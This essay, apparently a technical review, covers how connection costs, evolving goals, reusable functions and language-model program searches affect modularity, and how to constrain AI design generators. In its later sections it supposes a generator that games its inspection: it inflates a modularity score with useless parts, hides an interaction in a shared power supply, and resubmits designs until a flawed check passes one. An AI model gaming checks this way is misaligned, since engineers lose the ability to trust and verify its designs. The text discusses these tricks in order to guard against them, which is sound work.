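The effect also depends on the setting. In the noise study, the same kind of penalty on absolute weights gave sparse but non-modular wiring in a small linear network. This doesn't contradict the results of Shi and colleagues, who trained nonlinear networks on several tasks and measured function instead of wiring, but it does mean that a sparse network isn't necessarily modular.

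Shi and colleagues repeated the basic extraction in 23 small transformers and again found weights that favoured particular answers, but they did not vary the penalty as they had in the main experiment. They also point out that they specified the subtasks and the separate outputs themselves. Separate outputs may help the last layers specialize, but the low score without a penalty shows that they aren't enough.

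Specialization did not seem to reduce accuracy on other tasks. When the experimenters weighted errors on one answer five times as heavily, accuracy on all five answers improved in two cases. In two other cases, the favoured answer improved and the others got worse. The networks were more specialized in the first two cases.

### Connection costs in reinforcement learning

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a connection cost to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions by trial and reward. They used three small grid worlds. In two of them, one flat and one three-dimensional, the network had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it had to reach the correct one of two keys.

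As in the retina experiments, longer connections were penalised more, and the program could move units to shorten them. The penalty was roughly log(d|w| + 1) for a connection of length d and strength w, which favours one strong connection over several weak ones. In the two-by-two linear model, a penalty on absolute values was the same for the modular row (1, 0) and the entangled row (½, ½). If every connection has length 1, the logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

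As the penalty increased, the networks separated into parts that each handled movement along one axis. In the key task, both parts still used the input that identified the correct key, even at the highest penalty, because the task required them to share it.

Soligo and colleagues measured structural modularity as the share of each module's total connection strength that stayed inside it. They measured functional modularity by changing a module's weights and observing what the network did. In one network, setting all the weights in one module to a large negative value reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In another, doing the same to a different module reduced up and down moves by 95%. Functions were less cleanly separated in a network with a lower connection cost, where disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%.

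They also found that a standard algorithm for finding the division with the highest Q, the usual measure, tended to split modules between layers, because a layered network connects only neighbouring layers. They got better results by also considering which units were active together.

At the point where modules appeared, the success rate fell by an average of 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. These figures probably overstate how much modularity reduces performance. The modular networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters, and at high penalties on connections they increasingly relied on information about the goal rather than the obstacles. Some of the loss may come from having so few connections rather than from their arrangement.

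In a separate experiment with the video game Pong, the cost produced one sparse module instead of several. The sparsity was still useful because the few remaining connections made it obvious that the network relied on the opponent's position, which would be a weakness against an opponent who played differently. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the network, performance dropped only slightly.

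### Competition between groups of units

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) left the weights unconstrained and made groups of units compete to pass on their signals. They divided a layer of 512 units in an image classifier into four groths, and only the group with the strongest activity passed on its signals for each image. Training rewarded clear selection of one group per image. It also rewarded using all four groups about equally overall, which prevents the same group from being selected for every image.

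Training didn't specify which images each group should handle, but related classes, such as different kinds of dog, tended to go to the same group. The researchers measured how much the chosen group revealed about the image's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. The figure rose from 0.036 with ordinary training to 0.649 with competition, while accuracy fell from 58.77% to 57.84%. Training with the penalty that Golechha and colleagues used to keep weights inside clusters gave only 0.049, at about the same accuracy. This agrees with their finding that clustered weights don't produce specialized clusters.

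These are measurements of functional modularity, based on which group the network uses. The comparison with ordinary training is somewhat unfair because the order of units within an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so its "groups" are arbitrary too. They would reveal little about the class even if the network contained modules elsewhere.

Disabling one group at a time is a better test. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on classes that mainly used the disabled group and on all other classes.

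| | Second hidden layer: own / other classes | Third hidden layer: own / other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 22.4 / 11.4 | 27.3 / 9.2 |
| Clustered weights | 37.4 / 15.5 | 24.5 / 10.6 |
| Ordinary training | 32.2 / 21.6 | 19.9 / 13.1 |

In the second layer, the gap between own and other classes is 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 with ordinary training. In the third layer, it is 18.2 with competition and 6.8 with ordinary training. The evidence for functional specialization is therefore good in the third layer but weak in the second. The clustered networks also have large gaps, but they use their groups unevenly, and in the third layer most classes belong to one or two of the four groups.

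A control experiment showed that a group can specialize in one kind of input without becoming a usable module. Rossigneux and Haroun kept the competition rewards but let all the groups pass on signals during training. The groups still became associated with particular classes, but they worked poorly when the researchers ran them one at a time, because each had learned to rely on the others.

The method also worked on two more modern types of image network, with accuracy changing by less than one percentage point in either direction. However, competition only assigns roles to the groups, because the researchers chose the number of groups and set the initial boundaries between them.

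### A learned preference for regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues tried to get gradient descent to produce the kind of order found in Picbreeder networks. They trained a second network, an autoencoder they call a *unified factored organizer*, to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity. They then penalized the main network when its activity was hard to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty pushes the main network towards them.

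When networks learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden units of those with the organizer followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. On division modulo 97, a transformer with the organizer and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) generalized in about a twelfth as many training steps as one with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs each. Without weight decay, the organizer could reduce the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the work of training the organizer.

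This is evidence only about orderly representations, not modularity. Faster learning suggests that the new representation is useful, but a regular pattern of activity can spread across an entire network, and division modulo 97 has no obvious separate subtasks for modules to perform.

### Varying goals

The AI Safety Camp team had proposed testing varying goals under gradient descent, and a small informal trial posted online did something similar. Each network's input was two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. The fixed goal was to output x + y, while the varying goal was to output ax + by, where a and b were whole numbers that changed at random every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, a and b were both 1, so every network finished on the same task.

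The experimenter then changed one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed. A network with a separate detector for each digit should show a smaller change, because the other digit's detector would be unaffected. The score fell from about 0.68 with the fixed goal to about 0.55 with the varying one.

This result is suggestive at best. The experiment had only about four runs of each kind, some networks with the varying goal failed to learn at all, and the experimenter was dissatisfied with the score, which measures functional modularity only roughly.

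The design also allows an entangled solution. The second-to-last layer had two units. With the fixed goal, one unit could hold the sum, and the network would never need to represent the digits separately. With the varying goal, the two units together must hold enough information to recover both digits, but they don't have to hold one digit each. If they hold x + y and x − y, the last layer can compute any ax + by with weights of (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Such a network could adapt to every new goal as quickly as one with separate detectors, even though both units would change whenever either digit did.

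## Searches that start from ready-made modules

An experimenter can build modules into the encoding, so that every candidate design has a place for them from the start. With only a connection cost or a changing goal, the search has to find the modules.

### Automatically defined functions

John Koza, whose group evolved the crossover filter with the interconnected halves, pioneered *genetic programming*, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to evolve computer programs. Each program is a tree of nested operations. Most new programs come from *crossover*, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch of another.

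A standard test is the even-parity problem, in which a program receives several true-or-false inputs and must return "true" if an even number of them are true. Koza allowed the program to use only the operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. The problem is hard because changing any input reverses the correct answer, so a program that ignores one input gets exactly half the cases right.

A programmer would probably compare the inputs in pairs. Let EQ(a, b) be true when a and b are the same:

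EQ(a, b) = (a AND b) OR (a NOR b)

With four inputs, the answer is EQ(EQ(a, b), EQ(c, d)). But a plain tree can't define EQ once and reuse it. Each argument appears twice in EQ's formula, so the outer EQ has to contain two complete copies of EQ(a, b) and two of EQ(c, d). If each operation and input counts as one point, EQ takes 7 points and the four-input program takes 4 × 7 + 3 = 31. An eight-input program built the same way takes 127.

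Koza's *automatically defined functions* (ADFs) let a program reuse its own code. Each program has a main branch and one or more function branches, which the main branch can call with different arguments. All the branches evolve together, and the score depends only on the final answer. If a function branch evolves into EQ, which takes 7 points, the main branch needs three calls to it and four inputs, which add another 7 points. The total is 14 points instead of 31 for four inputs, and 22 instead of 127 for eight.

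To compare searches, Koza estimated the *effort*, meaning how many programs a search must test to have a 99% chance of finding a solution. If a fraction P of runs succeed within a given number of generations, the number of runs needed is

R = log(0.01) / log(1 − P), rounded up

and the effort is R × population × generations. On the four-input problem without ADFs, 35% of runs with a population of 4,000 succeeded within 29 generations. That makes R = 11 and the effort 1,276,000.

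*Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes* (Poli, Page and Langdon) collects the results for larger problems. The table gives effort in thousands of programs tested. Chellapilla largely repeated Koza's experiments, but used several kinds of mutation instead of crossover.

| | Five inputs | Six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Koza, without ADFs | 6,528 | 70,176 (estimate) |
| Koza, with ADFs | 464 | 1,344 |
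| Chellapilla, without ADFs | 2,100 | no figure |
| Chellapilla, with ADFs | 126 | 121 |

With five inputs, ADFs reduced the effort by a factor of 14 in Koza's experiments and 17 in Chellapilla's. Koza's six-input figure for the search without ADFs is an extrapolation, because that search never solved the problem.

Poli and colleagues note that Koza's reported solutions all evolved a function equivalent to EQ or its opposite, XOR, and used it extensively. These modules appeared under a fixed goal, as the encoding explanation would predict. Reuse was easier than in the neural networks that learned two separate adders, because a function call does the routing that those networks had to learn.

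Parity is an unusually favourable test because repeating one small function solves the whole problem. Much of the difficulty also comes from leaving EQ and XOR out of the permitted operations. Poli and colleagues gave a search all 16 possible two-input operations and changed its mutation and crossover to make smaller adjustments. It solved the six-input problem without ADFs at an effort of 17,000, about 79 times less than Koza needed with ADFs. They changed several things at once, but a suitable ready-made part may well help more than the ability to evolve one.

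Supplying only the ideal part can backfire, however. When the number of inputs is even, a program built entirely from EQ gets either every case right or exactly half of them, so the search has no intermediate scores to guide it.

### Redundant code

Without ADFs, Koza's search found parity programs with 45 points for three inputs, 149 for four and 347 for five, each in a single run. Comparing inputs in pairs takes 19, 31 and 55 points, even with the copying that a plain tree requires. Some of the excess is redundant. For example, the three-input program uses five points to compute b as (b AND b) AND b.

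Another of Koza's programs had to use three "address" inputs to select one of eight "data" inputs. The evolved solution had 37 points. In one place it tests an address input inside a branch that runs only when that input is true, so the test always has the same result. Simplifying such passages reduces the program to 22 points without changing its behaviour.

In the simplified program, one address input chooses between two halves, and each half uses the other two address inputs to select from its own four data inputs. Evolution had produced this modular structure under a fixed goal and without ADFs, but redundant code made it hard to see.

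Programs *bloat* when they keep growing without scoring better. Poli and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in a wide variety of applications. If the score ignores length, removing useless code doesn't improve it, and any short program has endless longer equivalents. Useless code may even protect a program from harmful mutations, as unused cells may have done in Thompson's circuit. But if every point has the same chance of mutating, Poli and colleagues expect some pressure towards shorter programs, because longer ones undergo more changes and most changes are harmful.

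Redundancy is a different fault from entanglement, because an engineer can delete a redundant test without changing anything else. Duplicated code is a third fault. An engineer can repair one copy of EQ without affecting the others, but must find every copy to change the rule everywhere. In the terms that Kumar and colleagues use for neural networks, such a program is fractured but not entangled.

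### Generative grammars

Physical designs can also reuse parts if the encoding is a set of instructions for building the design instead of a list of its parts. In *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots*, Hornby, Lipson and Pollack (2001) evolved building instructions based on Lindenmayer systems, which are sets of rules that repeatedly replace symbols with other symbols.

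Suppose one rule replaces "robot" with four copies of "leg", and another replaces "leg" with "bar, joint, bar". Together, they produce a robot with 12 parts. If a mutation adds a second joint to the "leg" rule, all four legs get one. With a plain list of parts, the same change takes four separate mutations. If each has a 1% chance of occurring in a given offspring, all four will occur together once in 100 million offspring on average.

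Hornby and colleagues argued that automatic design can produce more complex objects only if it reuses modules, and that reuse also makes the results easier to build and test. Their system produced robots that could move in two dimensions, along with the robots' controllers. Its encoding allowed modules to be made from smaller modules and the same module to be used repeatedly, both of which would be difficult with a plain list. The robots show that evolution can work with such an encoding, but not that complex designs require one.

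Four identical legs still push against each other through the robot's body, like the repeated blocks in an optimized beam. The encoding also sets a hard limit on the search because, as *Generative Representations for Computer-Automated Evolutionary Design* points out, a design system cannot produce a design that its encoding cannot express.

### Programs written by language models

Many recent searches replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites programs. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. The language model proposes changes, the evaluator tests the results, and the best correct programs go back into the pool of candidates.

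A search in which a language model edits programs has ready-made modules from the start. Languages such as Python and C++ have functions with named arguments, a person usually chooses the starting program, and the model, unlike random mutation, learned to program from code that people organized for other people to read. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's changes move programs towards standard forms from its training data, which could narrow the search. This is hard to establish while selection is operating, since programs may also converge on a form because it scores well.

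A language model familiar with modular code won't necessarily write it. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) tested models on *coupling*, how much modules depend on each other, and *cohesion*, how much the contents of one module belong together. The models had learned both principles but applied them unreliably. Irrelevant material in the code made them much worse at identifying coupling, and they did poorly on cohesion when they had to find the problems without guidance.

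Comparisons with human code have produced mixed results. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which ChatGPT's code was more complex than human code. But Assunção (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, found that model-written code had fewer bugs overall and needed less effort to fix. The exceptions were some competition-level problems, where the models introduced structural faults that the human solutions didn't have. None of these findings directly measures how modular the models' own programs are.

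### Code that agents extend repeatedly

A program's structure matters more when somebody has to add to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, by having them write programs and then extend them several times. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to divide it into parts.

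In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. The agent can add a language fairly easily if it keeps the language rules in a separate module, but if it puts Python-specific rules throughout its first version, it will have to rewrite much of the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions, which they call *structural erosion*. Each function has a mass of

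C × √(number of lines)

where C counts the independent paths through the function and rises with each branch or loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and C = 20, and ten functions with 16 lines and C = 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 200/360, or about 0.56.

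They also measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The table compares programs written by 15 models with 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Between the first and last stages, the average number of highly complex functions in an agent's program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one helper function would have been enough.

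Erosion rose by about 0.026 per stage in the agents' programs, compared with a median of 0.005 per sampled step in the human projects. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each stage adds a whole feature while a human commit may change only a few lines. The human projects are also established code, while the agents started from nothing and were told only to solve the problem. The gap in average erosion is stronger evidence of a real difference, because it was similar for hobby projects and major frameworks.

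When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But its program also passed every test at fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Code quality still generally declined from stage to stage under such prompts, although GPT-5.4's code improved.

More capable models did not consistently write better-structured code. Under the basic prompt, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

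Erosion is only indirect evidence about modularity. A long, complex function may have a simple interface with the rest of the program, and splitting it into ten functions that all modify the same data would lower erosion without making those functions independent. Verbosity grew almost entirely through duplication, which is redundancy rather than entanglement.

The benchmark resembles the experiments with changing goals, since its later stages often build on the same subtasks. But those experiments had a population of designs, and selection favoured the ones that adapted fastest. In the benchmark, each agent has only one program, and nothing removes a version that is hard to extend. Without selection for fast adaptation, changing requirements are unlikely to produce modules unless the agent plans for future changes.

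### Long optimization against a score

*SlopCodeBench* tests what happens when a program is repeatedly extended, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's keeps improving a program's score on one task. Modules tend to disappear when the goal is fixed and mutations are random. They may or may not disappear when a language model makes the changes.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 searches with four AlphaEvolve-like systems, on tasks from mathematics and competitive programming. On the mathematical tasks, the median final program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the programming tasks, which began with much larger programs, the length and the number of constants stayed about the same.

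About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 searches. Restoring deleted lines wastes effort, but it doesn't necessarily leave redundant code in the final program.

Many of the changes left the program's structure alone, and the most common kind adjusted numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through the searches and tuned only their constants, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one the full search had found. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but more likely than other edits to raise the score.

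These searches gave the starting program's structure little chance to break down. Each ran for 100 iterations, compared with 25,000 generations in the retina experiments, and the best final program was typically only four to six edits away from the start. A program that is still modular after six edits by a language model may no longer be modular after thousands.

Other studies have found more growth. van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, analysed searches in which language models designed optimization algorithms. Programs tended to get longer during a search. More complex code generally performed better on two of the three kinds of task and worse on the third, route planning. They also measured how clustered each program's syntax tree was, as an indicator of modularity. This measure is doubtful because a syntax tree records how the text is nested, not which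 functions depend on the same data.

Program growth is at least partly controllable. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025), the best of several searches alternated between asking the model to simplify its program and asking for a completely new one. Its programs improved without bloating, while those from the other searches often grew without performing much better.

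Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, prompted the model to keep programs within a length limit. Models don't always follow such instructions, so the researchers made selection depend on length as well as performance. A program ranked lower if another performed at least as well and was at least as short, and lower still if the two were similar. This resembles a connection cost, but it penalizes lines of code instead of connections. A short program can still be entangled, and dividing a program into functions often makes it slightly longer, so a penalty on length could discourage modules.

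None of these searches tracked coupling, so they don't show whether modular form survives long optimization. A direct test would use a task with known subtasks, run the search for thousands of steps, and check at intervals how many functions a programmer has to edit when one subtask changes. The result should depend on what the score rewards. The model's tendency to write modular code may preserve the modules if only correct answers count. If the score rewards speed, merging two functions or letting them share stored results could raise it, and the search would then favor changes that break down the boundary between them.

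These studies also cover only software. Hardware description languages, which engineers use to write chip designs as text, have modules with declared connections too, but physical effects can link parts of a chip that are separate in the text.

The evolved program is sometimes a tool for finding the design that people will use. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that then searched for the mathematical object of interest. Such a program could be neatly divided into functions and still produce a non-modular circuit or structure, so researchers would have to measure the modularity of the output separately.

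## Constraining AI design generators

A *design generator* is an AI or optimization system that produces designs for people to build or use. Anyone who wants modular designs can constrain the generator in four places: the encoding, which limits what it can express; the objective it optimizes; the conditions under which it tests candidates; and the inspection a finished design must pass.

Engineers already constrain generators in some of these ways, but mostly for reasons other than modularity. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (2026) describes recent work that adapts a model's objective or architecture to engineering requirements, or uses a second model to reject infeasible candidates. These methods aim to produce designs that would work in practice, which even highly entangled designs can do.

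To compare the four, suppose a generator has to design a chip with two parts, a driver that powers a pump and an alarm that must go off when the voltage from a pressure sensor passes 2.45 volts. In the diagram, each part has ten internal connections, and one wire between them signals to the alarm whether the pump is running. Q is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups.

But both parts share a 5-volt power supply. When the pump runs, the driver draws 0.5 amps through 0.2 ohms of supply wiring, which lowers the voltage to 4.9 volts. The alarm compares the sensor's voltage with half the supply voltage, so it goes off at 2.45 volts, as required. When the pump stops, the supply returns to 5 volts and the alarm goes off only at 2.50 volts. If every test took place with the pump running, this design would get a perfect score. The driver also warms the chip, which could shift the alarm's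 threshold further.

### Restricting the components

The evidence for constraining the encoding comes mainly from searches whose encoding has a built-in place for modules, such as the function branches in Koza's programs. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2026) provides an engineering example in which a language model can fall back on ready-made parts. Its system, ATLAS, used the model to design a converter that turns a voltage into a binary number. The model first wrote each component's circuit from scratch, guided by published designs and automatic rule checks. If that failed, it had to choose from templates prepared by experts and could make only minor changes.

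For an 8-bit converter, the circuits written from scratch contained errors, but the templates produced a converter that met every target. Its accuracy was equivalent to 7.59 ideal bits, against a target of 7.5, and it used 6 microwatts, against a limit of 8. For a 4-bit version, the model switched to simpler templates and again met the targets. A 10-bit version reached the equivalent of only 8.93 ideal bits, against a target of 9.5, probably because the templates were made for 8 bits.

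This is evidence that templates make circuits more likely to work, but not that they make circuits more modular. It may also become outdated quickly, because the main model was GPT-4o. Kochar and colleagues found that newer models avoided GPT-4o's basic mistakes, though they still made wiring errors in a single component.

ATLAS also worked only with schematics and ignored the chip's physical layout, where heat and supply wiring would matter. One template the model chose came with a warning that it needed careful layout. In the pump example, a library of approved drivers and alarms would not remove the fault, because the driver and alarm would still share a supply. The encoding could give every module its own supply and a minimum distance from its neighbours, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

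### Charging for connections

Connection costs have the best experimental support of any constraint on the objective. They made evolved networks more modular and more accurate on the retina problem, and related penalties worked in some networks trained by gradient descent. The strength of the penalty may not need fine tuning. Clune and colleagues applied the connection cost to a quarter of the comparisons between networks in their main experiment, and got similar results when they applied it to all of them.

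The algorithm also doesn't require weighting performance against cost. It searches for designs that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other, so an engineer could compare several and decide how much performance to give up.

The penalty applies only to connections that the program counts. In the pump example, the wire between the driver and the alarm is penalized, but the dip in the supply voltage carries the same information without a penalty. A generator penalized for wires might therefore drop the wire and rely on the dip, which would make the diagram look more modular and the real circuit harder to take apart. This is a prediction, since the connection-cost experiments simulated networks with no such hidden path. An engineer could also penalize supply fluctuations and heat if the simulator models them accurately.

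### Varying the tests

Changing the goal during evolution produced modules in some experiments but not in others. Changing the physical conditions has a clearer but narrower benefit. Garvie and colleagues' robot controllers worked on both halves of a chip only when evolution had tested them on both, but this did not establish that the controllers were modular.

In the example, testing with the pump both on and off would expose the fault, but the generator might patch it instead of separating the parts. It could set the threshold at 49% of the supply voltage and add 0.049 volts whenever the wire signals that the pump is running, so that the alarm goes off at 2.45 volts in both conditions. If an engineer later installs a more efficient driver that draws 0.3 amps, the supply falls only to 4.94 volts and the alarm goes off at 2.47 volts. The circuit passes more tests than before but still depends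 on one particular driver.

Testing each alarm with several different drivers would rule out this patch. The length of the tests matters too. If the chip takes ten minutes to warm up, a generator that tests each candidate for five seconds will miss most of the effect of heat.

### Inspecting the finished design

Inspection is the only constraint people can apply without access to the generator. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models run engineering software to design the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine. An automated reviewer scores each candidate on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search stops only when the overall score is at least 85 out of 100 and no individual score is below 60.

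The best candidate scored 91. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave it approval in principle after three rounds of questions and some refinements. The design needed 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a comparable foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years.

One approval is weak evidence for Yu and colleagues' conclusion that their threshold faithfully predicts professional judgement, because they submitted no design that fell below it. The approval also covers only the concept and does not replace detailed design or inspection during construction. For 11 existing projects, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.717 with scores based on published rules.

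Their most demanding review stayed outside the search, which is worth copying. A generator that can resubmit designs indefinitely will eventually get a bad one past an imperfect inspection. If an inspection wrongly passes 1% of bad designs and its errors are independent, the chance of it passing at least one of 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

None of the reviewer's five scores measures modularity, so the review would not detect a lack of it. An inspector would accept the pump chip based on its diagram, but would reject it after switching the pump off and measuring the alarm's threshold.

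### Tests for hidden interactions

The most direct way to find such interactions is to change one module and watch another while holding the declared signals at their normal values. In the example, if the tester disables the driver, the wire must still carry the signal that the pump is running. Any change in the alarm must then have come through some other path.

| Change to the pump chip | Supply voltage at the alarm | Alarm goes off at |
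|---|---|---|
| None (pump running) | 4.90 V | 2.45 V |
| Clamp the driver so that it draws no current | 5.00 V | 2.50 V |
| Replace it with a driver that draws 0.3 amps | 4.94 V | 2.47 V |
| Isolate the alarm by giving it its own supply | 5.00 V | 2.50 V |

Clamping shows that the driver matters. Isolating the supply shows which path is responsible, because the driver still runs and warms the chip as before. To test for heat alone, the tester could replace the driver with a small heater on a separate supply. Thompson used clamping to find that some unwired cells affected his circuit.

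Testing modules one at a time can miss combined effects. Suppose an alarm tolerates a voltage drop of 0.05 volts and two other modules each cause a drop of 0.03. Neither causes a fault alone, but together they do. A chip with ten modules has 45 pairs to check and 1,024 combinations of modules switched on or off. The measuring equipment can also become part of the circuit, as Layzell's oscilloscope did.

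These tests require the tester to know where the modules are. This may be difficult if the design includes a neural network, because a module need not be a set of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a network can be modular in combinations of units even when individual units respond to a mixture of things. If one unit holds x + y and another holds x − y, half their sum is x and half their difference is y. Removing either unit would damage both x and y, but removing the right combination would damage only one of them. The paper therefore tests a proposed division by removing one part at a time and measuring the damage to both the intended function and the others. An inspector who looked only at single units might reject a network whose functions are separable.

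### Freedom from interference

Safety engineers have long dealt with parts that affect each other in undeclared ways. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the term *freedom from interference*. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the 2011 definition: the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail. For example, the alarm would go off too late if the pump driver broke and stopped drawing current.

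This definition does not cover a failure of the shared supply itself, which would stop the driver and the alarm together. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) classes this as a common cause failure instead of a cascading one, and exida, a safety certification company, stresses that such failures have no bearing on freedom from interference. Engineers look for both common cause and cascading failures in a *dependent failure analysis*, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for single events or causes that could defeat the independence a design needs.

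Haworth, a developer at an automotive software company, points out the other gap, which is that an element can make its neighbour fail while doing its own job perfectly. In the example, the replacement driver runs the pump as it should, but the alarm goes off late because the driver draws less current. The 2018 definition of a cascading failure also begins with the failure of an element, so the gap seems to remain.

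The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) warns that programs running at once on different cores of an aircraft computer's processor can interfere with each other even if they exchange no data, because they share memory and internal connections. One program may slow another so much that the slowed program misses a deadline. The guidance calls any hardware feature that allows this an *interference channel*. For the most critical software, developers should identify these channels and verify that their countermeasures work.

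Under this guidance, a modular diagram is not enough to justify testing the parts separately. Developers may test each program separately if they have verified that the platform keeps every program within its share of memory, processing time and other resources. If they haven't, they may do so only where they have prevented or limited the interference, and they should test the rest with all the software running together on the real processor. The FAA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors, because the manufacturer keeps the processor's internal workings secret.

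The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has rules for chips that contain two copies of a safety circuit. According to IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from a German institute for workplace safety, the important measures include:

- physically separate blocks with a minimum distance between them,
- precautions against interference through the supply, such as a dedicated supply for each block,
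- diagnostics that respond if a defect heats the chip.

These measures address both hidden paths in the pump example. An engineer could build the first two into a generator's encoding and check all three at inspection. The measures covered only digital chips, though, and even there isolation is incomplete, according to the standard. Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes a note that engineers can't yet guard against every effect within a single chip well enough to justify the highest of the four safety levels.

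Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* calls full separation, with separate layouts, clocks, supplies and memories, the most effective way to prevent cascading failures, but also the most expensive, and typically feasible only in new products. Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety* describes a cheaper option, which is to keep a shared supply, monitor its voltage and switch to a safe state if the voltage leaves the permitted range. On the pump chip, the monitor would have to treat a 0.1-volt dip as a fault, even though this dip occurs whenever the pump runs.

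These standards require less than modularity in one respect, because they concern only interactions that threaten safety. Two parts can meet the standards even if they are heavily entangled in ways that affect only fuel economy or picture quality.

### Why a modularity score makes a poor target

Rewarding a high Q would be simpler, but the generator could raise Q without separating any functions, even if the score also rewarded performance. Q depends only on which parts are connected, or at most on how strongly, and not on what the design does. A search that rewards only Q will produce networks that are modular in structure but perform no task.

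One way is to add useless parts. Take four components that all connect to one another, for which Q is exactly 0. Now add two free-standing triangles that do nothing. The network has 12 connections, six of them in the original tangle, and

Q = [6/12 − (12/24)²] + 2 × [3/12 − (6/24)²] = 0.25 + 0.375 ≈ 0.63

The tangle is the same as before. An inspector can catch this trick by deleting parts that have no effect before computing the score.

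Hiding connections is harder to catch. If the pump chip's alarm detects the pump through the supply voltage and the generator removes the wire, Q rises from 0.45 to its maximum of 0.5. The score improves because the interaction has moved to the supply, so people can no longer see it in the diagram.

A generator can also have a high Q without any tricks. In Béna and Goodman's networks of two halves, Q follows from the fraction p of possible cross-connections that are present:

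Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

With 10,000 possible connections in each direction, a Q of 0.35 (p ≈ 0.18) leaves about 1,800 each way to carry a single bit, and a Q of 0.49 still leaves about 100, so it isn't surprising that specialization began so close to the maximum Q. Béna and Goodman suggest that designers who want functional modules may do better to encourage specialization by other means than to rely on sparse wiring.

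Rewarding Q on the retina problem produced mostly networks that did not separate left from right. Q is still useful as a quick screen, since a low value can help an engineer decide where to look first. Clamping and replacement tests are harder to pass by accident, but they also become targets if the generator is optimized against them, so some should be kept out of the search.

### The case for and against constraint

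The main argument for requiring modules is that people can check them separately. Suppose a design has ten modules with five operating modes each. If the modules are independent, 50 tests cover every mode of every module. If they all affect one another, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations to test. Much of this reduction in testing disappears if the modules interact through a hidden path, which is why the FAA's guidance ties separate testing to evidence of separation.

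Repair and reuse both depend on modularity. An engineer can replace a faulty driver without retesting the alarm only if the alarm doesn't depend on that driver. When ATLAS designed a 4-bit converter, it could swap one comparator for another because both were ready-made parts with a known role.

The usual objection to constraining a generator is that its designs will perform worse. The measured losses from building structures out of standard blocks ranged from about 1% to well over 100%, though repeated blocks are not quite the same as separable modules. A restricted generator may also miss good designs. For example, *Prompt-to-Parts* (2025) generates building instructions from a fixed library of brick-like parts, and if the library has no hinge, the model has to imitate one with other parts or leave it out. Restriction could make the search harder too, since engineers developed conventional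 architectures by planning from the top down, and small changes may not improve them.

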